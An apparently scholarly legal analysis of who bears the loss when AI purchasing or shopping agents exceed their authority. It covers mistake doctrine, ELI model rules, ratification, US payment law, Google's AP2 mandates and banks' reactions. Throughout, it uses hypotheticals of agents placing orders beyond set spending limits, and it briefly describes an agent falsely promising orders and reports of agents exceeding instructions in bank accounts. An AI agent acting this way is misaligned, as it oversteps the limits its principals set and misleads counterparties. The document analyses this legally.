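A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it, and no state appears to have enacted this one by early December 2026. It may spread through the 56-country Commonwealth, which adopted its own Model Law on Digital Trade in September 2025. The Commonwealth law combines UNCITRAL's model laws on electronic commerce in a single statute. According to Atkinson (2026), St Kitts and Nevis became the first member to start adopting the Commonwealth law when it opened a consultation in November 2025. Atkinson's outline of the statute includes sections on attribution and input errors, but no separate counterpart to Article 8. A country could therefore adopt the rule that binds deployers to contracts their software makes without the exception that sometimes releases them.

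Canada may take longer to adopt the new model law, since it has adopted none of these UNCITRAL laws since the first, from 1996, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. But more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted that first law, so a slow start does not mean the new one will fail.

### When the law of mistake releases the deployer

Without Article 8, a deployer will usually have to rely on unilateral mistake, the rule for contracts where only one side was mistaken. US courts often follow section 153 of the American Law Institute's second restatement of contract law. Under that section, the mistaken party can cancel the contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption and made the exchange materially worse for that party, and if that party did not bear the risk of the mistake. The other side must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, unless enforcing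 the contract would be unconscionable.

In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper mistakenly advertised a California dealer's used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995. The dealer had paid $35,000 for it. A customer tried to buy the car at the advertised price, and the Supreme Court of California found that a contract existed but let the dealer cancel it. Although the customer had no reason to know about the error, the court considered it unconscionable to make the dealer sell at that price.

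The company with the $40,000 order would find it harder to use this rule against an innocent seller. It may have agreed to a fair market price for goods it didn't want, whereas the dealer stood to lose $9,000 on a car it had meant to sell. If the seller noticed the mistake, the company would not have to prove unconscionability, but it would still have to show that it did not bear the risk. Under section 154 of the same restatement, a party bears the risk if it knows that its knowledge of the relevant facts is limited but treats it as enough. A seller could argue that this describes anyone who lets an AI agent spend money without supervision.

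The company also has to identify its mistake, which in law must be a false belief about facts that already exist. Nobody there had any belief about this order, and a wrong prediction of what the software would do does not qualify. The better argument is that the company believed its system was enforcing the limit when it was not.

#### *Quoine v. B2C2*

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal decided how the law of mistake applies when programs trade with each other. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it, using a program that took prices from other exchanges. In April 2017, the program lost access to those prices because Quoine had failed to update its systems, and it stopped placing new orders.

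With few orders left on the exchange, Quoine's software forced some customers who had traded with borrowed money to close their positions. It bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best available price. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program offered ether at about 10 bitcoin each when it lacked market data, while the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

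Quoine argued that the trades were void because its customers had made a mistake. Under Singapore's common law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside under equity, a more flexible body of rules, if the other side should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they occurred.

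The majority looked instead at the knowledge of the person who had written B2C2's program, from the time he wrote it until the trades. It asked whether he knew or should have known, when he set the 10-bitcoin price, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. The court found that he did not have this knowledge. He had included the price as a safeguard for when market data was missing.

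The majority also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work rather than about a term of the contracts. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. Jonathan Mance dissented because he thought any reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. He would have let Quoine reverse them.

#### Whether the programmer test works for AI

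The majority relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. The programmer had typed the price himself, so his reasons for choosing it were good evidence of what B2C2 knew. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, had also stressed that the programs did only what their programmers told them to, and he expected the law to develop further for AI.

Suppose a seller's AI agent accepts the company's $40,000 order. The developer trained the underlying model without knowing that either business existed. The seller's staff may have told the agent only to accept orders from customers with good credit. A court that looked at what these people knew would almost never find that they knew about a particular buyer's mistake. The seller could then keep the profit from obvious errors as long as no employee looked at the orders.

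The test can still cover a seller that deliberately designs its AI agent to exploit mistakes. Instructing the agent to find buyers whose software is malfunctioning and accept their orders quickly shows that intention, even if nobody could predict which mistakes would occur. UNCITRAL considered a broader rule for inferring a party's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the party started using it, but left the question to judges because national requirements and the circumstances of disputes vary so much.

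Mance's approach and the second condition of Article 8 are better suited to AI agents because both let a court ask what a reasonable person would have concluded, much like the careful-salesperson test for apparent authority. The danger is that a mistake will look more obvious to the court in hindsight than it did at the time. A price 250 times the market rate is an obvious error, but a $40,000 order from a business that usually spends $5,000 might just mean that the business is growing.

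### The European Law Institute's consumer rules

A shopper with an AI agent has less bargaining power than a company and is less able to test the software. In April 2025 the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent non-profit that proposes legal reforms, adopted model rules for this situation. According to the ELI's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025), the rules have 25 articles in five chapters and cover the design and supply of what the ELI calls digital assistants, as well as the contracts those assistants make.

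Article 22 contains the exception for unexpected purchases. The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) describes it as limiting the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. As described, the exception does not depend on whether the shop noticed anything wrong. If a shopper asks for one ink cartridge and the assistant orders ten, the shopper might not be bound by the order even if the shop had no reason to doubt it. The same shopper would have to pay under UNCITRAL's Article 8.

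Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised concerns at the ELI's webinar about whether this would be fair to traders. Tang also questioned whether treating assistants as tools separates the rules from agency law, because some of the rules resemble it. The resemblance is clear in Article 22, where an assistant that departs from what the consumer could reasonably expect is much like an agent acting without actual authority, except that the trader cannot rely on apparent authority.

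Other articles are meant to prevent the dispute. Article 6 requires the supplier to give the consumer a chance to confirm or object to the assistant's actions, or to let the consumer opt out of them. Article 15 requires the supplier to warn users about trading partners it learns are problematic. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official who spoke at the same event, welcomed the project but warned that some of its obligations might be too rigid and discourage innovation.

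The ELI's rules are proposals. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, Busch (2026), who helped to draft them, finds that current EU law gives little specific guidance on whether the consumer, the supplier of the AI agent or the trader should bear the loss from an unexpected purchase. Busch also points to an uncertainty that could affect purchases the consumer did want. EU law requires traders to ensure that online shoppers explicitly acknowledge that they are agreeing to pay, usually by pressing a button, and it is unclear whether an AI agent can give this acknowledgement for the shopper. If it cannot, the consumer may not have to honour the order, because EU law releases consumers when a trader fails to meet this requirement.

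The practical stakes are smaller for ordinary goods because EU consumers can already cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. Article 22 would matter more for flights or hotel bookings on fixed dates, which do not carry that right, and for shoppers who discover the order after the 14 days have passed. Consumers may also be able to recover their money under card and bank transfer rules in some cases.

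### Letting businesses write their own exception

Businesses that trade with each other regularly can agree in advance who bears the loss from an unexpected order, without waiting for legislation. The European Law Institute and UNCITRAL are drafting model terms for this purpose in a joint project that runs until March 2027, according to the institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*.

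*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) attributes an automated system's action to the party using the system. It then offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome", and the choice between them could decide the dispute over the $40,000 order. The text is a draft dated 28 May 2026, which the ELI has not yet approved.

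| An outcome is unexpected if it | The $40,000 order |
|---|---|
| Falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | Unexpected if the contract states the $5,000 limit |
| Was not reasonable for the parties to expect, given the type of system and its purposes | Open to argument |
| Departs from parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract | Probably unexpected, even if the seller never saw the limit |

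The third definition is the riskiest for the seller, because a limit inside the buyer's software can count against the seller, who could not see it. Another draft term reduces the risk by requiring each party to match its settings to any parameters stated in the contract. If the contract allows orders of up to $50,000, a buyer with a private limit of $5,000 may be in breach of that term.

The parties also have to choose what happens after an unexpected outcome. The draft has four options:

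- The exception applies without any notice.
- The user objects promptly, and both parties review the action and may agree to release the user.
- The user gives prompt notice of whether it rejects or accepts the action.
- The user gives prompt notice that it rejects the action, and otherwise remains bound.

None of the options requires the seller to have known that anything was wrong, so they can protect the deployer more than Article 8 would. The second gives the weakest protection, because a seller who likes the deal can refuse to release the buyer. The third could let the buyer keep the orders that turn out well, although having to give notice promptly limits how long the buyer can watch the market before choosing.

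A seller might accept such terms if it also uses AI agents and wants the same protection for its own mistakes. For a seller that doesn't use agents, the safest combination is probably the first definition with the last option for notice. It would know the $5,000 limit from the contract and could have its system reject larger orders. If one got through anyway, a buyer that failed to object promptly would have to pay.

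## Ratification: accepting an unauthorised act afterwards

A buyer's behaviour after an order can oblige it to pay, even without a contract about unexpected orders. A company that knowingly keeps the goods from the $40,000 order could ratify the order and owe the full price, even if it proves that its AI agent had no authority to place the order and that the seller had no reason to think the agent did.

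No US court appears to have decided whether a deployer ratified an AI agent's act. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* reported in April 2026 that US courts had not directly addressed how agency law applies to AI agents. In June, another law firm, Frankfurt Kurnit, still described responsibility for them as unsettled. The best guidance comes from decisions about people and companies.

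### If the AI agent is only a tool

One objection is that ratification has no role here. The Restatement defines it as the affirmance of a prior act "done by another", and a tool is not another person. On this view, which *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021) defends, the $40,000 order was the company's own act, so it had nothing to ratify.

This objection doesn't help a company escape the order, because a company generally has to pay for what it ordered itself. The seller can argue that the company placed the order or, if it did not, that it accepted the order later. The second argument matters wherever the company can dispute attribution, as it might under E-SIGN. Contract law has a similar rule for mistake. A party that discovers a mistake and then treats the contract as valid usually loses the right to cancel it.

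### Acting for the deployer

Under section 4.03 of the Restatement, a principal can ratify an act only if the person who did it was acting as the principal's agent or claimed to be. Two decisions on the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a federal law that restricts automated calls and texts, show the effect of this requirement.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), a company called AC Referral sent texts advertising loans. It had no contract with the lenders who stood to benefit and had never heard of them, so the lenders could not have ratified its texts. In *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc* (2019), debt collectors told borrowers they were calling about loans owned by USA Funds, and took payments on its behalf. The same court held that a jury could find they had claimed to act for USA Funds, even though it had not hired them.

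An AI agent that orders goods in the company's name would meet this requirement if a court is willing to apply it to software. An order that doesn't mention the company could also qualify under the Restatement, which lets an undisclosed principal ratify, but not under English law. Section 4.04 also requires the company to have existed when the agent acted, which will seldom be in doubt.

### Assent by words, conduct or silence

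A principal can assent through any conduct that reasonably looks like consent. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a car dealer's salesperson defames a competitor on television without authority to speak for the business. The dealer ratifies the defamation by congratulating the salesperson on the appearance.

The consent has to relate to a particular act. DeMott describes a Colorado case in which a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without authority and disappeared with the money. The client then collected $25,000 from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The court held that this did not clearly ratify the settlement. Similarly, a manager who types "great work this week" to an AI agent has not approved an order the manager does not know about.

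Keeping a benefit can show assent because people don't normally keep goods they have refused to buy. California's Civil Code recognises ratification by accepting or retaining the benefit of an act "with notice thereof". Louisiana's Civil Code has a similar rule for someone who knows of an obligation and accepts its benefit.

A principal's silence is harder to interpret. Harris (2024), in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, concludes from fifteen Supreme Court cases that a principal who knows the material facts can become bound by waiting too long to object. The permissible delay depends partly on past dealings, which may have led the seller to read silence as approval. German law is clearer, because a seller can demand an answer and the law treats a buyer's failure to reply within two weeks as a refusal.

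According to DeMott, US law doesn't require the principal to tell the seller or the agent that it has decided to ratify the act. The seller might therefore use an internal message, such as "The AI ordered too much, but we'll use it," to prove assent. Repeatedly accepting orders above the limit can also widen the agent's authority for future orders. If a company knowingly lets three such orders stand, a court may find that it had authorised the fourth.

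### Whether an unread log gives the deployer knowledge

Ratification normally binds a principal only if the principal knows the material facts. For the $40,000 order, these probably include what the AI agent bought and at what price. A log might contain these facts, but it doesn't show that anyone knew them if nobody has read it.

The Restatement makes an exception for a principal who realises that it lacks the facts and ratifies anyway. A court can infer this if the principal knew something that would have led a reasonable person to investigate. In one example, an agent buys a chandelier, and the principal accepts the purchase without inspecting the chandelier, despite knowing that it came from an old building. The principal takes the risk that the chandelier needs expensive rewiring.

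*Kristensen* shows that general knowledge of a risky activity may not be enough. Click Media, a marketing company, hired AC Referral under a contract that allowed AC Referral to advertise by text and required it to obey the law. The Ninth Circuit held that advertising by text, a common marketing method, was not a red flag. A company that knows its purchasing software is an AI agent would likewise have no particular reason to suspect a $40,000 order. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that published incidents have put harm from unauthorised actions within what a deployer "knows or ought to know". Those incidents are a reason to take precautions before using the software, but they are weak evidence that the deployer knew about a particular order.

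USA Funds had more specific warnings. Its audits had found debt collectors calling numbers without borrowers' consent, but it did not object when the same collectors kept working on its loans. It could also see daily, weekly and monthly reports on their performance. Two of the three judges held that a jury could find either actual knowledge or "willful ignorance". The company's lack of procedures to ensure that the calls were legal also suggested to them that it had arranged its business to avoid finding out.

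Judge Jay Bybee dissented. He pointed out that USA Funds had asked for corrections when its audits found problems, and said the majority's theory amounted to strict liability, meaning liability regardless of fault. The court later declined to rehear the case, according to Manatt.

These decisions suggest that having an AI agent's log without reading it does not amount to knowing what the agent did, but that ignoring a warning about what the log contains can have the same effect as knowledge. Suppose a manager sees that the software has spent $60,000 in a month against a budget of $25,000, and lets the orders stand without opening the list. A jury could find that the manager chose not to know. Deliberately sending alerts to an inbox that nobody checks would also count against the company, especially after *Henderson*.

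A deployer could answer by citing the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction on ratification, which requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" and "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". That requirement is hard to reconcile with ratification through willful ignorance. But *Henderson*, as a decision of the court itself, carries more weight than a model instruction, which only summarises the law for juries.

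The seller might also argue that the AI agent knew what it had ordered and that its knowledge counts as the company's, as an employee's often does. Mik (2026) asks in *A Warning on Agentic AI* whether the law should treat a principal as knowing everything in the model behind its AI agent. It should not do so for ratification, because almost every agent that exceeds its authority knows what it did. If that knowledge counted as the principal's, the requirement that the principal know of the act would hardly ever protect anyone.

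### Automatic payments and approval by a second AI system

Suppose the company's accounting software pays the $40,000 invoice automatically. Paying a bill is usually good evidence of assent, but here nobody knew about the order. Page states in *Necessity Of Full Knowledge Of Facts*, part of an old treatise on contracts, that delivering goods under an agent's contract does not ratify the contract unless the principal knew of it. The same reasoning should apply to a buyer's automatic payment. If a manager later discovers the payment and doesn't ask for the money back, that is much stronger evidence of assent.

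Many companies may have a second AI system check what the first one does. If the second system approves an order before it goes out, the question is one of actual authority, because the company has arguably authorised whatever its checking system approves. Ratification matters when the approval comes after the order has gone out.

The official comment to UETA gives some support to the idea that a company can assent through software. It states that the intention needed for an automated contract "flows from the programming and use of the machine" (quoted by Hoffman in *Agentic...Zombies?*). But nobody at the company learns about this order just because the system was programmed to approve orders, so the knowledge requirement is still a problem for the seller. The seller's best answer is that the company chose to have its software approve orders without anyone looking at them, and so accepted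 the risk of not knowing what they were.

That argument is strongest if the company gave the second system power to approve purchases of this size and all the details it needed to judge them. It is weak if the second system is a copy of the first and merely repeats its conclusion. A clerk cannot approve their own unauthorised order, so running the same software twice should not count as approval either. A person who clicks "approve all" on 300 orders without opening them is in a worse position than either company, because they consciously decided to approve the orders while knowing they lacked the details.

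A seller that saw the company's approval may not need to prove what the company knew. Under section 4.08, a company that appears to have ratified an order may be unable to deny the ratification if the seller reasonably relied on that appearance and would otherwise suffer a loss. A message from the company's accounts system reading "order reviewed and approved" could have this effect if it led the seller to turn away another buyer.

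### Keeping the good orders and rejecting the bad ones

A company has to accept or reject each transaction as a whole. Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, the notes to a Californian jury instruction, quotes a rule that a principal cannot split a transaction and take only the benefits. The company therefore can't keep $5,000 worth of the goods and return the other $35,000 worth unless the seller agrees.

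Ratification also makes the principal answerable for how the agent obtained the deal. If an AI agent won a discount by falsely promising monthly orders, the company could face a claim over that promise. In an illustration quoted in *Kristensen*, a customer writes that it is ordering more because of a new return policy, which the principal knows does not exist. If the principal accepts the order anyway, it takes the risk that its agent misled the customer. The illustration would also fit a sales chatbot that invents a policy.

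A principal can accept one transaction and reject a separate one, as Bradford White did when he accepted the farm his assistant had bought but rejected her sale of part of it. A company can therefore, in principle, go through thousands of orders and keep only those it likes. Suppose an AI agent places 100 unauthorised orders with different suppliers. By the time the company discovers them, 60 have each risen in value by $50 and 40 have each fallen by $100. Keeping all of them would cost the company $1,000. If it keeps only the 60 that rose, it gains $3,000 and leaves the other suppliers with losses of $4,000.

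This strategy has other limits besides the supplier's right to withdraw first. Under section 4.05, a ratification comes too late if changed circumstances would make it unfair to the supplier. A court might also treat closely connected orders as one transaction. And if one supplier received many of the orders, accepting the profitable ones could help that supplier prove apparent authority for the next.

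Hoffman describes a harder case where a purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers over a weekend. Because of a configuration error, it accepts a clause requiring the company to cover certain supplier losses. On Monday the company accepts goods and pays invoices as usual. Hoffman argues that by knowingly accepting the benefits, the company also ratifies the terms it never saw, and that a defence of ignorance "runs straight into willful blindness".

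This goes too far if nobody had any sign of the error on Monday, because receiving goods from regular suppliers is as ordinary as the marketing in *Kristensen*. Once the company learns about the clause, for example because a supplier relies on it, it can't accept more goods under these contracts and reject only the clause. Even before then, not knowing about the clause may not help the company, because an agent with broad purchasing authority may have had actual or apparent authority to accept ordinary supplier terms.

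### When the company becomes bound by the $40,000 order

Suppose the seller cannot rely on actual authority, apparent authority or attribution, so its claim depends on ratification. As before, the goods would resell for 70% of their price.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Has the company ratified? | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | The AI agent orders $40,000 of goods | No, nobody at the company knows | Have its systems block orders above $5,000 |
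| 1 June, a minute later | The same AI agent confirms the order automatically | No, an agent can't approve its own act | Hold large confirmations until a person has checked them |
| 4 June | The goods arrive and a warehouse worker signs for them | Probably not, if the worker knows only that boxes have arrived | Compare deliveries with approved orders |
| 5 June | Staff use $3,000 of the goods | Probably not, for the same reason | Keep a record of what they used |
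| 9 June | A purchasing manager reads the invoice and finds the order | Not yet, but the company now has the knowledge it lacked | Stop using the goods and stop any automatic payment |
| 10 June | The manager objects in writing | No | Offer to return the rest and pay for what staff used |

The company will probably owe a fair price for the goods its staff used, even though it did not ratify the order. If it pays $3,000 for them and the seller resells the remaining $37,000 worth for $25,900, the seller loses $11,100.

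If the manager instead lets staff use another $2,000 of the goods on 10 June, the company most likely becomes bound that day for the full $40,000, because it now knows about the order and is treating the goods as its own. It can't limit its debt to the $5,000 of goods it has used, even though that amount matches the AI agent's limit.

If the manager stops using the goods but says nothing, the date is less certain. A few days spent checking the logs should be harmless. By the end of June, a court could well find that the company had waited too long, especially if it normally reports mistaken orders within a day. The seller's position would be stronger if it had asked about payment and received no reply. If the seller turns down another buyer during that silence, estoppel could make the company liable even without ratification.

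The wording of the objection matters too. A company rejects the whole transaction if it writes, "We did not authorise this order and have set the goods aside for you to collect." If it writes, "We'll keep them for now and see what we need," the seller could argue that the company has accepted the transaction.

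## Payments by AI shopping agents that buy the wrong thing

A company that rejects an unauthorised order can refuse to pay for it, but a shopper usually can't, because an AI shopping agent pays at the checkout, before anyone objects. The shopper then has to ask a bank or card issuer for the money back.

Since the 1970s, US payment law has had rules for people who exceed a permission to pay, such as a son who borrows a debit card for petrol and buys a television. These rules determine whether the customer or the bank bears the payment, but not whether the sale binds the shopper. A store that has to return the money may therefore still be able to sue for the price.

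### Bank transfers and debit cards

Regulation E covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes the relevant text and its official commentary in CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*. A transfer is unauthorised if it meets three conditions:

1. A person other than the consumer initiated it.
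2. That person had no actual authority to initiate it.
3. The consumer received no benefit from it.

A transfer is not unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of getting into the account, such as a banking password. This exception applies until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. Under the commentary, it covers a family member or co-worker who "exceeds the authority given", and the consumer is "fully liable" until they notify the bank.

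The parent therefore pays for the television. This rule is defensible, because the bank can't know what the parent told the son, and the parent can take the card back. But it is much harsher than the rule on theft, under which a customer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of noticing loses at most $50. Even then, the bank can charge the customer only if it explained the liability rules beforehand, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*.

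The exception doesn't cover people who obtain the access device by fraud. The bank therefore bears most of the loss if a fake shopping app collects passwords and empties accounts, but the customer does if a genuine app carries out instructions incorrectly.

Regulation E doesn't protect business accounts. If a company's AI agent pays for a $40,000 order by bank transfer, the Uniform Commercial Code usually applies instead. It generally lets the bank treat the payment as the company's own if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that the company had agreed to.

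### Credit cards and *Towers*

The Truth in Lending Act protects credit card holders, including businesses, against "unauthorized use". Under 15 U.S.C. 1602(p), use is unauthorized if someone other than the cardholder uses the card without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder receives no benefit. Section 1643 limits the cardholder's liability for such use to $50 and requires the issuer to prove that a disputed use was authorised. America's Credit Unions' *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser* calls these protections "much more expansive" than those of Regulation E.

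They protect the cardholder less when the cardholder has handed over the card, because "apparent" authority depends on what the merchant could reasonably believe. The leading example is the Second Circuit's *Towers World Airways Inc. v. PHH Aviation Systems Inc.* (1991). PHH had leased a jet to Towers and issued it a credit card for fuel. Towers let the jet's chief pilot, Fred Jay Schley, use the card for flights carrying Towers executives. He also charged about $89,000 of fuel for charter flights, though another company had agreed to pay for that fuel. Towers argued that it owed only $50 of this.

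The court could not tell from the conflicting testimony whether Schley had actual authority, but it found that he had apparent authority and held Towers liable for the full amount. Towers had made him the pilot and given him the card, which carried the jet's registration number, and he had already used it for the same jet with permission. Airlines' fuel sellers were used to pilots paying this way and had no reason to care who the passengers were.

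The judges did not decide whether lending a card for one purpose always creates apparent authority for others, though several state courts had held that it does. They rejected the argument that PHH had known about the limit. An issuer could not realistically tell every merchant about every cardholder's private restrictions, so a cardholder who wants to stop the charges has to take the card back or cancel it.

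Under CFPB's official commentary on credit cards, *Comment for 1026.12* (2018), the rule is almost the same as for bank transfers. A cardholder who gives someone a card is liable when that person exceeds the authority given, until the cardholder tells the issuer that the person may no longer use it. The agency's advice to the public, *What is an unauthorized use of a credit card?*, is a little more cautious, stating that using a borrowed card for a different purpose "may still be considered an authorized use".

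### Whether an AI agent is a "person" who was given access

Regulation E defines a person as a natural person or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A shopper might therefore hope that the exception doesn't apply, because they never gave a person access to the account.

But the first condition also uses the word "person", since a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. If the software is merely the shopper's tool, the shopper made the payment and is liable for the full amount. Telling the bank that the software may no longer pay might not help, because any later payment would still be the shopper's own. The shopper would need to change the password to stop the software from paying.

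The company that runs the AI agent is an organisation, so a court could treat it as the person who initiated the transfer. If the shopper gave that company the password, the exception applies and the shopper is liable for the payment. But once the shopper tells the bank to stop accepting the company's transfers, any later transfers are unauthorised, and the bank is liable for most or all of the amount.

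The shopper has the strongest case when the company never received the password, for example because its AI agent works in a browser where the shopper has already logged in. The shopper could then argue that the company initiated the payment without having been given an access device, which would leave nearly all the loss with the bank. Perplexity's Comet works in a similar way, but the Ninth Circuit held that Comet's user was the one who accessed Amazon. A bank would cite that reasoning even though it concerned a hacking statute.

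How the software is classified usually matters less for credit cards. If it is a tool, the cardholder used the card, and if the company behind it used the card, the company will often have had apparent authority to do so.

### The $600 headphones

Suppose a shopper tells an AI agent to buy headphones for under $100, and it buys a $600 pair. The shopper had given the card number and banking password to the company that runs the agent. The store refuses to take the headphones back, and the shopper leaves them in the box. Using them would give the shopper a benefit, which would undermine any claim that the payment was unauthorised.

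**If the agent paid by credit card**, the shopper will probably owe the issuer $600. The agent had no actual or implied authority to spend that much, but the store saw a valid card, the shopper's name and address, and an ordinary purchase. The *Towers* court observed that merchants normally regard anyone entrusted with a card as free to spend up to its limit.

The result could change if the store had received the $100 limit with the order, because it could hardly have believed that the agent was allowed to spend six times as much. The shopper could then owe nothing. Under the CFPB's commentary, a cardholder isn't liable for even the $50 when someone without authority orders online using only the details printed on the card, since the issuer has provided no way to identify the user.

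The issuer could reply that the *Towers* judges doubted a cardholder could avoid liability by telling a merchant about a limit, and that the CFPB's rule on people who exceed their authority has no exception for merchants who knew about the limit. The shopper could answer that the statute requires apparent authority, and that another CFPB comment leaves the meaning of authority to state law. The shopper seems to have the better argument but could still lose.

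If the store won't resolve a dispute, credit card holders can generally raise against the card issuer any defence they have against the store, up to the amount they still owe for that purchase. So if contract law releases the shopper from the sale, they may be able to refuse to pay the issuer too.

**If the agent paid by bank transfer**, the shopper bears the $600 loss because the shopper gave the company the password. What the store knew doesn't change the bank's position.

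| | Credit card | Bank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| The store had no sign of the limit | Shopper probably bears $600 | Shopper bears $600 |
| The store saw the $100 limit | Issuer or store probably bears it | Shopper bears $600 unless the store has to repay it |
| The shopper had already told the issuer or bank to stop the company's payments | Issuer or store bears it | Bank bears most or all of it |

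A shopper who uses an AI agent is safer giving it a credit card than a banking password, and safer still giving it a virtual card that declines charges above $100.

### What Google's payment protocol records

A store or bank can act on a spending limit only if it can see the limit. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a technical standard for showing stores and banks what the user approved. The current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two digital documents. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay.

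If the shopper wants the agent to buy the headphones later without asking again, the process works as follows:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the shopper wants and drafts "open" mandates with conditions, such as a price below $100.
2. A screen controlled by ordinary code, and not by a language model, shows the conditions to the shopper, who approves and digitally signs them. The mandates also name the agent's own digital key, so that no other software can use them.
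3. The agent chooses a pair, and the store sends a signed checkout with the product and price.
4. The agent "closes" the mandates by signing versions tied to that checkout. Changing the price afterwards would break the link.
5. The store checks the purchase against the shopper's conditions. The provider of the payment details, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment. Either must refuse if a condition fails.
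6. The store and the payment processor return signed receipts.

If the shopper is present, the process is simpler, because the shopper sees the final checkout and approves it directly.

The $600 purchase should fail at the fifth step, so AP2 could prevent many disputes, but not all. The agent might omit the price limit when it drafts the mandate, and the shopper might approve the draft without noticing. The agent might also buy a $95 pair made for children, which meets every written condition, or the store might skip the check.

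In each case the mandates would show what the shopper signed and what the store received, but not who has to pay. AP2 does not cover how this evidence is used in disputes, and its overview describes the aim as helping payment networks establish their own principles of liability.

The same record can also lead to different results depending on the payment method. A signed $100 limit that the store ignored would help a shopper who paid by credit card, but not one whose agent used a banking password.

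Without a protocol like this, the evidence held by different parties may not be linked. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The store has a record of an order from the user's account, the AI provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The agent may have used a shopping permission that the user granted weeks earlier and that the store's system still accepts.

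### Card disputes and the banks' response

Many card disputes never reach a court, because the card networks have private rules for reversing payments. In a chargeback, the issuer takes the money back from the store's bank, and the store can contest this with evidence. Under an earlier AP2 text, stores would submit mandates as evidence, subject to the network's rules, and PayPal promotes mandates to developers as "dispute-grade evidence". If the agent left the price limit out of the mandate and the shopper signed it, the signature would help the store.

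The usual grounds for disputing a card charge don't fit the headphones purchase well, because nobody stole the card and the store delivered what it had advertised. The checks that the CFPB suggests for investigating unauthorised use include comparing the delivery address with the cardholder's home and the purchase with past spending. These checks might catch a thief, but they probably won't flag headphones that an AI agent sends to its user's home. An issuer can still choose to bear the loss, because the law doesn't require it to hold the cardholder liable.

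Visa and Mastercard are building ways for AI agents to pay, although many shoppers remain wary of letting them (Sataua, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, 2026). Banks have been more cautious. In September, a group of global banks used a set of principles for AI shopping to warn of safety risks (PYMNTS, *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side*, 2026).

On 13 October JPMorgan Chase told investors that it was blocking some services that let AI agents move money with customers' passwords. Its executives said customers could be liable if such an agent did something the customer did not want (EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026)). Nine days later Axios reported that major US banks had found outside agents in customers' accounts, and that some of these agents appeared to exceed their instructions. Reuters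 could not immediately verify the report, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

*Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that Wells Fargo decided to treat an AI agent's actions as the customer's own from 24 November. This probably changes little for customers who hand over their passwords, because Regulation E already has much the same effect. It should not affect customers whose passwords a fraudster obtains, because federal law doesn't let a bank's terms waive the protections for unauthorised transfers.

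Banks disagree about whether AI agents should be able to pay with customers' credit cards. JPMorgan blocks agents that shop with a card number the customer has given them, while agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup (PYMNTS, *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards*, 2026).

A New York enforcement attorney said at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The provider can prevent the mistake more easily than the shopper can. But Regulation E and the credit card rules divide the loss between the customer and the bank or issuer, so a shopper who wants the provider to pay needs another legal basis.

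### Consent in the EU and UK

Under the EU's 2015 Payment Services Directive and the UK regulations based on it, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. A shopper who allowed an AI agent to spend up to €100 can argue that they never consented to a €600 payment. The bank can reply that the shopper agreed to treat any payment confirmed with their credentials as one they consented to. The bank can't always rely solely on its record that the credentials were used, but it can refuse a refund if the shopper was grossly negligent in sharing them.

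Online payments in Europe often require the payer to approve the exact amount in a banking app. A shopper who sees €600 and taps "approve" has consented to the payment, whatever they told the agent.

Under European law, shoppers can ask their bank to refund even a payment they authorised if the store initiated it, they had not agreed to an exact amount, and the amount was more than they could reasonably have expected. They must ask within eight weeks. Someone who usually spends €50 and told an agent to "buy some headphones" might recover a €600 payment.

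## Harm to people who never dealt with the AI agent

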